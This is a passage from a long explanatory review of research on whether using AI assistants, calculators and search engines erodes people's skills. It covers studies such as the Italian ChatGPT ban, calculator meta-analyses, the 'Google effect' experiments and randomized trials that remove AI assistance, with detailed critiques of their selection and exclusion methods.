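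Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study of the same ban, which Bonabi and colleagues describe, compared the four days before the ban with the first four days after it began. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of programmers' work. Less experienced programmers improved on both measures when they lost ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' output gained most from having it. Disruption should be greatest in the first few days, so these results are some evidence that it doesn't fully explain the later fall. But four days is a very short time in a software project, and much of the work published in those days may have been almost finished when the ban began.

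### Customer support during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) includes the earlier measurements that the Italian study lacked. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and access to it raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average.

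The assistant sometimes failed and offered no suggestions. During these outages, workers still performed better than they had before getting the assistant, so they kept part of their gains. The benefit was larger for those who had used the assistant longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions more closely, which is the opposite of the pattern that lost skill would have produced.

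The assistant was trained on conversations of the company's best workers, so its suggestions were examples of good practice that people could remember and reuse. But part of the improvement during outages may reflect ordinary experience, because workers who had used the assistant for longer had also done the job for longer. Workers also chose how closely to follow its suggestions, so those who followed them most closely may already have differed from the others. In customer support, quick, familiar answers work well, so the result may not apply to work that depends on spotting rare problems.

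These workers had also only recently started using AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to skill loss than anything in the Italian or customer-support studies, because the accountants had not done the tasks themselves for years. But forgetting a procedure is different from becoming worse at reasoning, and someone who once knew it may relearn it quickly.

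## Experiments with calculators and search engines

The accountants had used their system for more than a decade, but researchers had not chosen who would have it. From 1969 onwards, calculator researchers often chose which classes would learn mathematics with calculators and which without, then compared the pupils' test scores. A calculator does much less than a chatbot, but few tools that take over mental work have been studied in controlled comparisons for so long.

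### Lessons with calculators, tests without them

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 research reports on calculators in schools, most of them doctoral dissertations. In each study, a comparison group covered the same mathematics without calculators. A meta-analysis converts results from different tests to a common scale so that researchers can average them. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the findings as a journal article in 1986.

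The analysis separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't. Only the tests without calculators measure pupils' unaided performance.

| Pupils' ability | Calculators allowed in the test | No calculators in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Better at calculation and problem solving | No clear difference |
| Average | Better at both | Better at both, except in fourth grade |
| High | Better at problem solving only | No clear difference |

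*Results for pupils taught with calculators, relative to pupils taught without them.*

The right-hand column shows that average pupils who had learned with calculators did better with pencil and paper than their comparison groups, and other pupils who had learned with calculators did about as well as theirs. This is evidence against the idea that calculators generally weaken arithmetic. The exception was fourth grade, when American pupils are nine or ten, where sustained use appeared to damage average pupils' basic skills.

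Fourth-graders are still learning long multiplication and division, so a calculator could easily replace practice they need and keep them from mastering these skills. But the analysis found no such harm in third or fifth grade, and it compared so many combinations of grade, ability and skill that one negative result could have occurred by chance. The result is a reason for caution with beginners, but only weak evidence that calculators are especially harmful at age nine.

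Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54 studies, mostly newer ones. Pupils taught with calculators again did better when they could also use them in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had held back their skills. A later British review, quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, also concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic. The Education Endowment Foundation, which published that review, still advised primary schools against daily calculator use.

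### How much weight the trials can bear

Averaging weak studies in a meta-analysis doesn't correct their flaws. Brookings' *The Brown Center Report on American Education* (2000) criticized most calculator trials for lasting only a few weeks and doing too little to make the groups comparable. Some researchers trained the teachers of the calculator classes but not the other teachers. Others measured success with letter grades or with tests the teachers had written. An enthusiastic, newly trained teacher could raise scores enough to hide some harm caused by the calculators.

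Even random assignment may not help much when researchers assign whole classes. *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement* describes a nine-week trial with 171 sixth-graders, in which the researcher randomly assigned six classes rather than individual pupils. There are at most 20 ways to divide six classes into a calculator group and a comparison group of fixed sizes. Even if calculators made no difference, the division most favorable to calculators would come up at least 5% of the time. One excellent teacher could decide the result, even though the researcher also tested the pupils beforehand.

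The number of results in Hembree's analysis also overstates the strength of its evidence. The 79 reports supplied 529 results, nearly seven each, and results from the same pupils tend to be correlated. Few of the studies covered children below third grade, who have the most arithmetic still to learn. According to Brookings, a 1997 review of 24 newer studies also included few on younger pupils, and none of those tested whether calculators affected how they learned to calculate.

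The trials are therefore good evidence that using calculators in ordinary lessons for a term does not cause a large, general loss of arithmetic skill. They provide much less evidence about how a child is affected by using a calculator for everything from the age of six.

### Surveys that point both ways

Surveys of calculator use show how misleading the gap between heavy and light users can be. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know, asked children how often they used a calculator in mathematics classwork. These are their average mathematics scores in 2000:

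| Use of a calculator in classwork | Fourth grade | Eighth grade | Twelfth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 210 | 279 | 308 |
| Weekly | 230 | 276 | 292 |
| Monthly | 240 | 275 | 286 |
| Never or hardly ever | 235 | 268 | 283 |

Daily calculator users had the lowest average score in fourth grade and the highest in eighth and twelfth grades. Someone who saw the results for only one grade might conclude either that calculators harm arithmetic or that every pupil should have one, depending on the grade.

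The reversal could mean that calculators harm beginners and help older pupils, which would fit Hembree's result for fourth grade, but selection can explain it just as easily. In fourth grade, a pupil who can't do the sums may need a calculator every day. By twelfth grade, the daily users probably include many of the pupils taking advanced courses. In NAEP, twelfth-graders who used graphing calculators averaged 311, compared with 286 for those who didn't, and the device alone is unlikely to account for the 25-point difference.

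Brookings describes how weak arithmetic might lead to calculator use among younger pupils. A teacher who has to cover percentages and decimals might find on the first day that the class can't add or subtract whole numbers, and hand out calculators so the lessons can go ahead. A survey at the end of the year would then find low scores alongside daily calculator use, even though the low scores came first. Black and Hispanic fourth-graders were also considerably more likely than white fourth-graders to report using a calculator every day, so differences between schools and in family income may have contributed to the link between daily use and low scores.

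Teachers can also select stronger students for calculator use. According to NCES's *Calculators and Computers*, which draws on the 1990 survey, teachers gave high-ability classes more access to calculators. This may help explain why the 1996 results differed depending on who reported calculator use. When fourth-graders reported their own use, daily users averaged 209 and those who never used a calculator averaged 232. When their teachers reported it, daily users averaged 228 and non-users averaged 219.

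The same children could produce both results even if calculators had no effect on them. Suppose a school has two classes. In the stronger class, half the pupils score 250 and half 230. In the weaker class, half score 230 and half 210. In both classes, the lower-scoring half use a calculator every day on their own, and the others don't. The daily users then average 220, 20 points lower than the rest. But suppose the teacher of the stronger class has calculators out every day and reports daily use, while the other teacher counts only whole-class calculator lessons, which happen once a month. Going by the teachers' answers, the class with daily use averages 240, 20 points higher than the class with monthly use.

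The teachers and pupils seem to have been counting different things. A third of the pupils reported daily use, but only about 5% of teachers did. Brookings suggests that the pupils may have counted individual work and even games.

Nation's Report Card's *Classroom Context* reports that in 2009 fourth-graders who always used a calculator in tests averaged 208, while those who never did averaged 242. The gap was also 34 points in 2000, on a slightly different question. Its persistence doesn't strengthen the evidence that calculators do harm, because weaker pupils could have been using them more throughout. In 2000, fourth-graders who simply had a calculator for schoolwork scored slightly higher than those who didn't, averaging 231 compared with 227.

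The NAEP scores don't measure purely unaided performance either, because pupils could use calculators on about a third of the test. The scores could therefore understate any harm that relying on calculators does to pupils' unaided performance.

### Remembering what a computer has saved

Research on search engines began much later and has mostly taken place in the laboratory. The best-known studies are four experiments that Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in 2011. The phrase "Google effect" comes from their paper's title. The experiments tested different things, and only some concern memory.

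In Sparrow and colleagues' first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. People are slower to name a word's colour when the word is already on their mind. After hard questions, the students were slower with words such as "Google" than with words unrelated to computers. The researchers took this to mean that people think of computers when they don't know something. The experiment did not test whether anyone remembered less.

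In the second experiment, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. The researchers had told half of them that the computer would save what they typed and the other half that it would erase it. Participants then wrote down as many statements as they could remember, and those who expected the computer to erase their typing remembered more. The researchers had also told some people in each group to try to remember the statements, but this made no clear difference. The experiment supports the claim that people retain less when they expect to have the information later.

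In the third experiment, each participant saw a message after every statement saying the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder or erased it. Participants later recognised the erased statements better than the saved ones. This is stronger evidence in one respect, because it compares the same person's memory for saved and erased statements.

In the fourth experiment, the computer told participants which of six folders each statement was in. People remembered the folders more often than the statements, which the researchers took as a sign that we remember where to find things in preference to the things themselves. But the folder test was easier. People had to recall the statements without a prompt, while for the folders they got a reminder of the statement and had six names to choose from, so a guess would be right about one time in six.

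LSE Business Review's *Claims that the internet damages our memory and cognition may be unfounded* (2017) points out that nobody in these memory experiments looked anything up online. The British Psychological Society's research digest adds that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. The experiments are evidence about what people do when they trust a record, so they apply to Google only if people trust it in a similar way.

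### The experiment that failed to replicate

In 2018 a large team repeated 21 social science experiments first published in *Nature* and *Science*. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the project under *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. Thirteen experiments produced a clear effect in the original direction. The colour-naming experiment by Sparrow and colleagues was one of the eight that did not. Hesselmann repeated it in 2020 and also found no conclusive evidence for the effect.

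The failed replications undermine the claim that hard questions make people think of computers. They don't show that the Google effect is a myth, as some people have concluded, because the replication team did not repeat the experiments on saving and erasing.

Those experiments have held up better, but with a condition. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they consider the saving reliable. This makes sense, because people still need to memorise information that a computer might lose. It may also explain why the effect appears inconsistently, since participants in a laboratory have little reason to believe they will see a file again.

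Searching online can also reduce learning when people are trying to learn. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021) had people study for a quiz by either searching the internet or reading the same information without searching. Across five experiments, the searchers did worse on the quiz. They were at least as confident as the others that they had mastered the material, so they probably would not have noticed that they needed to study longer. This tests internet use more directly than saving trivia to a folder does, and it is good evidence that people learn less within a session when they search.

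### Not memorising is different from being unable to

Suppose Tom saves a colleague's phone number and can't recall it a week later. He might have a bad memory, or he might never have tried to learn the number. To find out, someone would have to give him a new number, tell him he can't write it down, and see how he does.

The third experiment by Sparrow and colleagues comes close to this test. The same people did worse on the saved statements than on the erased ones, minutes apart, so they could still memorise but did so selectively. The result shows a change in effort and in what people learned, but it is not evidence of skill loss.

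Storm and Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered the second list better, presumably because they could stop trying to remember the first. Someone who measured memory only for the saved list would have seen a loss and missed this benefit.

Years of looking things up might still weaken memory itself. As with GPS, testing that would take a trial lasting months. Participants would also have to believe they couldn't look up the material during the final test, because people who expected to have access might make less effort and appear to have lost ability.

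### Searching leads to more searching

Most experiments assign people a tool and measure their performance, but Storm, Stone and Benjamin measured how much people relied on the tool later. They had one group answer difficult trivia questions with Google and another answer them from memory, then gave both groups easier questions and let them choose how to answer. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016) gives the main result in its title.

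The people who had started with Google were more likely to use it again. According to Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, a press release on the study, they also spent less time trying to remember before they searched, and 30% of them didn't try to answer even one easy question from memory.

Because the researchers decided who started with Google, poor memory can't explain the difference between the groups. Some heavy users in surveys may therefore rely on a tool only because they have used it before. Dana's employer, for instance, might have required chatbots for one project, and she might have kept using them.

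The study doesn't show that anyone's memory got worse. The 30% who never tried might have known many of the answers. Searching also made sense if the aim was to be right, since Neuroscience News reports that the internet group answered more accurately. But if each search makes the next one more likely, people will gradually get less practice at recalling, which is the first step in the models of declining skill described earlier.

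Using a tool doesn't always make people depend on it. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) reviews a British project called CAN (Calculator-Aware Number), in which primary pupils could use calculators in mathematics lessons. Afterwards, they were more likely than other pupils to calculate in their heads, and they chose more efficient methods. Their schools may have differed from the comparison schools in other ways, so the calculators may not have caused the difference. The pupils had also learned when a calculator was worth using, whereas Storm's participants received no such teaching between the hard questions and the easy ones.

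### What carries over to AI

The calculator results are an uncertain guide to AI because a chatbot can do more of a pupil's reasoning than a calculator can. One question in the US mathematics survey asks fourth-graders how much farther Kitty must drive on a 1,723-mile trip if she has already driven 849 miles and plans to drive 300 miles a day. A pupil with a calculator still has to realise that the 300 is irrelevant and that the answer requires subtracting 849 from 1,723, whereas a pupil with a chatbot can paste in the whole question and copy the answer.

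Another question is which calculation would tell Martha how many rows she needs for 32 seeds if she plants eight in each. The choices are 32 + 8, 32 − 8, 32 × 8 and 32 ÷ 8. A calculator is nearly useless here because the pupil only has to choose the operation, but a chatbot can choose it for them.

Calculators may therefore have helped pupils with problem solving because they left the reasoning to the pupils. A class that spends less time on long division has more time to work out which calculation a problem needs. If AI does that too, pupils could lose the practice that calculators made time for. The reassuring meta-analyses can't rule this out, since almost none of the pupils in them had a tool that could do the reasoning for them. The findings apply better to someone who works out an argument alone and asks AI only to check the arithmetic.

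Findings about the timing of help may apply more readily to AI. A tool that replaces practice is likely to harm someone still learning a skill more than someone who already has it, whether the skill is long division or writing an argument. The fourth-grade result is weak evidence for this, but it is hard to say more because there is little research on younger children.

The findings on habit are probably the safest to extend to chatbots, because they depend less on what the tool does. Yu and colleagues found the same carry-over with chatbots as Storm's team did with Google. However, people give up different things by relying on each tool. Someone who forgets a fact can usually look it up again. A manager who has a chatbot compare two suppliers without following the comparison can look up the recommendation later, but will be no better prepared to judge the next pair.

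## Trials that provide an AI assistant and then remove it

A manager who let a chatbot compare one pair of suppliers may be worse at comparing the next pair than a colleague who did the first comparison alone. Researchers can test this kind of claim in about an hour by randomly assigning people to two groups, giving one group an AI assistant for a set of tasks, then removing it and having both groups do the same new tasks unaided. Random assignment protects the comparison from selection only if the researchers keep everyone they assigned.

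Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these trials measure the effect of access, because researchers let people choose how to use the assistant. Fan also argues that a measure of learning should cover how much people retain over time and whether they can apply what they learned to new problems, but many of these trials test people within minutes.

### Twelve fractions with ChatGPT, three without

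In the first of three experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, 354 people recruited online did 12 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and getting harder. ChatGPT was available in a sidebar to 191 of the participants. It already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The other 163 worked alone. The assistant then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

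The second experiment, with 667 people, added three easy problems that everyone did unaided at the start. The third gave 201 people reading questions of the kind used in American college entrance tests: one at the start, five with or without ChatGPT, and three at the end. These are the results for the final, unaided problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Cohen's *d* for solving (95% interval) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
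|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | −0.42 (−0.66 to −0.19) | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% | 1% |

The people who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. In the second, the gap was six percentage points, or one fewer correct answer for every five or six people.

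The evidence that they also gave up more easily is weaker. They skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but in the second, by far the largest, the difference could easily be due to chance (*d* = 0.10, interval −0.07 to 0.26). The paper's title nevertheless states without qualification that AI assistance reduces persistence.

### How an exclusion rule let selection back in

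Researchers often exclude participants who aren't paying attention or can't do the task at all. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This excluded 41 of the 163 people working alone (25%) but only 6 of the 191 with ChatGPT (3%).

The rule was the same for everyone, but someone who couldn't add fractions would fail it when working alone and pass it by copying ChatGPT's answers. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept most of its own, so the two groups were no longer alike by the final test.

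A rough calculation shows that selection could account for most of the 16-point gap. Suppose a quarter of each group would have failed the rule without help. That would be about 48 of the AI users, but the researchers removed only six, so about 42 of the 185 who remained would have failed without AI. Suppose also that AI had no effect on anyone. The other 143 would then solve 73% of the final problems, like the controls. If the 42 weaker people solved 10%, the AI group would average 59%, which is 14 points below the controls. If they solved 30%, the gap would be 10 points.

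Liu and colleagues identified this flaw and designed the second experiment to avoid it. They based exclusions on the three problems at the start, before anyone had seen ChatGPT. This removed 41 people from each group, 11.7% of the AI users and 12.9% of the controls. The effect shrank from a *d* of −0.42 to −0.19 (another version of the paper gives −0.20).

Selection probably explains much of the shrinkage, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples, and if the true effect were the same in both experiments, chance alone would produce estimates this far apart about 12% of the time.

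The AI users had solved slightly fewer of the easy pretest problems than the control group, so the groups didn't start level. Combining the changes the paper reports for its subgroups gives a fall of about 3.5 points for the AI group between the pretest and the final test, and a rise of about one point for the control group. That makes the gap between four and five points instead of six, and its 95% interval would run from about −10 to +1. Comparing changes adds noise, especially with only three problems in each test, so this doesn't overturn the result, but it does show that the true effect could be close to zero.

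### People who leave before the end

Dropout can cause the same problem without any exclusion rule. Participants struggling through fractions alone have more reason to quit than those copying answers from an AI. If the weakest members of the control group leave, its average score will be higher than if everyone had stayed.

Across the three experiments, the AI groups contained 644 people and the control groups 578. If everyone had an even chance of joining either group, a split this uneven would happen about 6% of the time, so it may be luck. It could also have arisen if some controls gave up and the totals included only people who finished. In the second experiment, the control group would have needed about 27 more people after exclusions to match the AI group. If those people had solved 40% of the final problems, the control average would have been 74%, and the gap between the groups would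 have been three points instead of six.

Liu and colleagues checked whether weaker participants dropping out of the control group could explain the result. In the second experiment, they looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems, about 140 in each group. The controls solved 85% of the final problems and the AI users 78%. In the third experiment, they removed the two AI users with the lowest scores to make the groups equal in size, and a gap of 11 points remained. These checks make it unlikely that such dropouts explain the whole result. They can't rule out that impatient people dropped out of the control group, since an impatient person may be good at easy fractions.

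The safest approach is to compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who quit or ignored the instructions. If researchers have to exclude people, they should decide whom to exclude using only information collected before the groups' treatment began to differ.

The second and third experiments met that standard better than the first. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a *d* of about −0.24 (interval −0.39 to −0.10). This puts the average AI user at about the 41st percentile of the people who worked alone. Fan's summary figure for all three experiments is about −0.42, more than twice the estimate from the largest.

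### What the remaining gap could mean

Skill loss is the least likely explanation. Most adults learned fractions many years ago, and a 15-minute session is very unlikely to erase what they know. The controls did about as well on the final problems as on the pretest, even though two of the three final problems were harder, so they had probably improved with practice. That improvement may be the main reason for the gap between the groups.

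The controls had good opportunities to improve. They worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves and saw the right solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. People who copied correct answers from ChatGPT would rarely have seen these corrections. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, repeated a practice problem exactly, and another also included 2/3 + 1/4, so anyone who had worked these out a few minutes earlier had a head start. In the reading experiment, every question was about how the author of one text would respond to another, so the controls had extra practice at that kind of question.

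Motivation may also explain part of the gap. Participants received the same pay if they skipped the last three problems, and skipping let them finish sooner. Dividing the share of problems solved by the share attempted gives a rough estimate of skipping's effect. Among attempted problems, the gap is about 11 points in the first experiment, 4 in the second and 7 in the third, compared with 16, 6 and 13 across all problems. Skipping could therefore account for between a third and a half of the difference.

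That calculation is only approximate, because people tend to skip what they can't do. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, but someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip a division problem. People who lose motivation can also type in a careless answer instead of skipping.

The sudden loss of the assistant could also have affected the results. Participants were told in the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but they got no further warning when it disappeared. In the second and third experiments, the controls had a sidebar of worked examples or reading tips that disappeared at the same moment, which helps to separate the effect of AI from the effect of a changed screen. But the worked examples contained nothing new, and losing them is hardly comparable to losing an assistant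 that can answer every problem.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people give up sooner. Getting answers in seconds may change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. People who rely on AI may also never find out what they can do without it. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure expectations about time or beliefs about ability.

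Researchers could separate these explanations by adding more groups, or arms, to the trial:

| Possible cause | Extra arm | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed practice | People who take the pretest, spend the practice period on something unrelated, and then take the final test | They score about as low as the AI group |
| Lower motivation | People with and without AI who learn just before the final test that each correct answer earns money | Payment removes the gap |
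| Sudden removal | People who use AI and then do a few unscored problems alone before the final test | The gap disappears after the warm-up |
| Skill loss | People who rely on AI, and others who neither practise nor use AI, all tested weeks later for money | The AI group still scores lower than the idle group |

The idle group in the first row would be the most informative. In the second experiment, people who had practised alone solved 77% of the final problems and AI users solved 71%. If an idle group also solved 71%, the whole gap would come from the practice AI users had missed. If the idle group solved 77%, practice would have had no effect, and something about using AI would have lowered people's scores.

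It would also be useful to give one group a printed answer key instead of the chatbot. If that group did just as badly afterwards, the harm would come from having answers available, not from anything special about AI.

Trials with several arms need many more participants, but some researchers are planning them. *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, a registered plan for an online trial of Americans aged 18 to 25, has five arms. One arm gets no AI assistance, and the other four get it under different combinations of two task conditions, which the researchers are keeping private for now. Comparing those four arms can show whether the conditions change AI's effect on people.

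### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Missed learning is easier to identify when nobody has the skill at the start. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

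The developers who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the others about 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect is large, with a *d* of about −0.74, which means the average AI user would score at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 26 people, and the 95% interval for *d* runs from about −1.3 to −0.2.

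The people without AI did better even though they had finished less of the work. Four of these 26 people ran out of time before completing the second program, while everyone with AI completed both. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by making mistakes. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the task, while the typical AI user ran into one, and the extra errors often involved ideas that the quiz later tested. For instance, a developer who forgets that Trio has to wait for an operation to finish gets a warning, and has to understand the rule to clear the warning.

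This explanation makes sense, but nobody assigned the errors at random, and the researchers had not planned to compare types of question. They could test the explanation by adding a group whose assistant writes code with planted mistakes that people have to fix without help. If that group did as well on the debugging questions as people who had no AI, practice with errors would be the likely reason.

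The participants knew nothing about Trio beforehand, so what the paper's discussion calls the "erosion" of debugging skills and understanding was missed learning.

With only 26 people each, the two groups may have differed from the start despite random assignment. On a short test of related concepts beforehand, six people in the group without AI got full marks, compared with three in the AI group. But the AI group finished a warm-up exercise faster, in 6.5 minutes versus 8. Adjusting for the warm-up time hardly changed the result (*d* = −0.73). A small advantage in background knowledge in the group without AI could still have contributed to the gap.

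The incentives also differed from those of a real job. Everyone received $150 whatever they scored and had instructions to work as fast as possible. Some AI users said afterwards that they had been lazy and wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. Developers who expected to use the library for the next year might have taken more care. Anthropic also points out that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict longer-term skill.

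### When the control group uses AI anyway

In any online trial of this kind, people assigned to work without AI might use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the control group did so. About 25% still did in the second pilot, after the researchers gave stricter warnings. Some participants also used AI for the quiz. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules.

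Cheating in the control group can make the measured effect too small or too large. Suppose that using AI during practice lowers quiz scores by 16 points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it then. The control average falls by four points, and the trial finds a gap of only 12. If the same people also use AI during the quiz, their scores may rise instead, and the measured gap may be larger than 16 points.

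Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI tools and required answers in fractions to discourage calculators. Those measures wouldn't stop someone from using ChatGPT in another window. The AI users might also have used their own chatbots after the assistant was removed, which would have hidden some of the harm. Without recordings, it is hard to tell which kind of cheating was more common.

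The pilots also show how much an estimate can change when researchers improve a design. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users scored 1.7 standard deviations lower on the quiz than the controls. The controls had lost a lot of time to basic Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main study. The difference in the main study was less than half as large. Small samples also often exaggerate effects, so the researchers had planned the main study around an effect half the size of the pilot's.

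### Puzzles with partial help

The assistants in both trials could do the whole task. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that gave only part of the answer. People used logical clues to work out the order of six objects. They worked unaided for about eight minutes, then under one of three conditions for 20 minutes, and then unaided again. One group had no AI, another could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object per puzzle, and the third could ask it to reveal three. Asking reduced the one point earned for a correct solution by 0.2.

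The researchers scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. The median rose from 1.89 in the first phase to 3.35 in the last, so people generally got better with practice. Those who could see three positions ended up about as good as those who had no AI, while those who could see only one ended up worse. The paper calls this difference significant, but its *p*-value was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Since most participants improved, the group that saw one position probably improved less rather than lost skill.

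Surprisingly, the assistant that gave more help did less harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that revealing one position interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier, since the clues sometimes already implied that position. They may be right, but with 47 people in one group and 42 in the other, chance is also a reasonable explanation.

The result for the three-position group is also compatible with the fraction experiments. Comparing 43 people with 42 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and the effect on fractions was probably less than half of that. The conditions were also more favourable to learning, because participants lost points for asking for help, earned a bonus for performing well, and saw the full solution after each puzzle. People in this group asked for help on only about three puzzles in ten, so they still got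 plenty of practice.

Exclusions are also a concern here. Of the 160 people recruited, the researchers dropped 28 for reasons including failed attention checks, extreme scores and "inconsistent AI-use reports". The last reason would apply mainly to people offered AI. If the people dropped for that reason were also careless at puzzles, removing them would make the AI groups look better than they should, the opposite of the error in the first fraction experiment. The paper also reports that heavy users learned less than similar people who didn't use AI, but the heavy users chose how often to ask.

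### Essays, brain recordings and a fourth session

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that AFP linked to "less critical thinking capability" also took AI away from people who had been using it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a fourth session, some ChatGPT users wrote without tools, and some people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT.

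During the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. Its members also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands while writing alone. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these participants were not fully engaged. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt".

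The results from the first three sessions describe people's engagement and their memory for their own essays, not their ability. The first and last essays were four months apart, but that doesn't mean the study made participants rely on ChatGPT for four months.

Only the fourth session tested what happened after people lost the assistant, and it reintroduced selection. The study had assigned tools at random, but only 18 of the 36 people in the two groups that swapped completed this session, and those 18 weren't randomly chosen. If the people who returned from the group without tools were mostly keen writers, and those who returned from the ChatGPT group were mostly people with free time, the two sets would differ even if ChatGPT had affected nobody.

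The researchers also had no suitable comparison for the people who switched. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that participants in the fourth session reused earlier topics, so familiarity could have changed both their brain activity and their essays. They recommend adding groups that keep the same tool while writing on a familiar topic. Such groups would also help account for missed practice, since by the fourth session the group without tools had already written three essays unaided for the study, while the ChatGPT users were attempting their first.

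The analysis also has problems, according to the commentary. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. They counted a connection between two electrodes as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. By that count, the ChatGPT group had more connections in the beta band than the group without tools. The researchers also contradict themselves about the fourth session. They report in the results section that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but they report the reverse in the discussion.

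Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, but 54 participants would be too few for most purposes, and 18 certainly are. They also note that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used nothing, and take this as evidence against the idea that handing over more work always does more harm. But with 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

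Kosmyna has described the results more cautiously than much of the coverage has. The *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website calls the study preliminary and lists its small, local sample among its limitations. Kosmyna told Scientific American (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*) that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain" and can't establish whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

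## Classroom and workplace trials of what people retain

Solving fractions online for a fixed payment is a poor model of school or work, where people have reasons to learn and need what they learned days or months later. Some researchers have therefore run trials in classrooms and law firms, or waited a day, a week or longer before testing people without AI. People learned less with AI in some of these trials and more in others.

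### Maths practice with answers or with hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey to three kinds of maths practice. One group could use OpenAI's GPT-4 without restrictions. Another could use a version that offered hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions. The third practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

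According to Riva and colleagues, pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but their exam scores were 17% lower. A version that gave hints removed most of this loss.

The 17% loss is relative to the comparison group's score. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 out of 100, those with unrestricted GPT-4 would have averaged about 25. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, express the same loss as 0.19 standard deviations, which puts the average GPT-4 user at about the 42nd percentile of the pupils without AI. The loss is close to that in the better-designed experiments on fractions and reading, although the pupils here were practising for a real subject.

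The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 is more informative than the comparison with no AI. Pupils were assigned a version at random, and both groups used the same underlying model and took the same exam, so the difference must come from how the researchers set up the AI. But the researchers changed two things at once, so pupils who got hints may have done better because they had to find the solutions themselves or because the teachers' hints were good. These pupils also did only about as well as they would have after ordinary practice.

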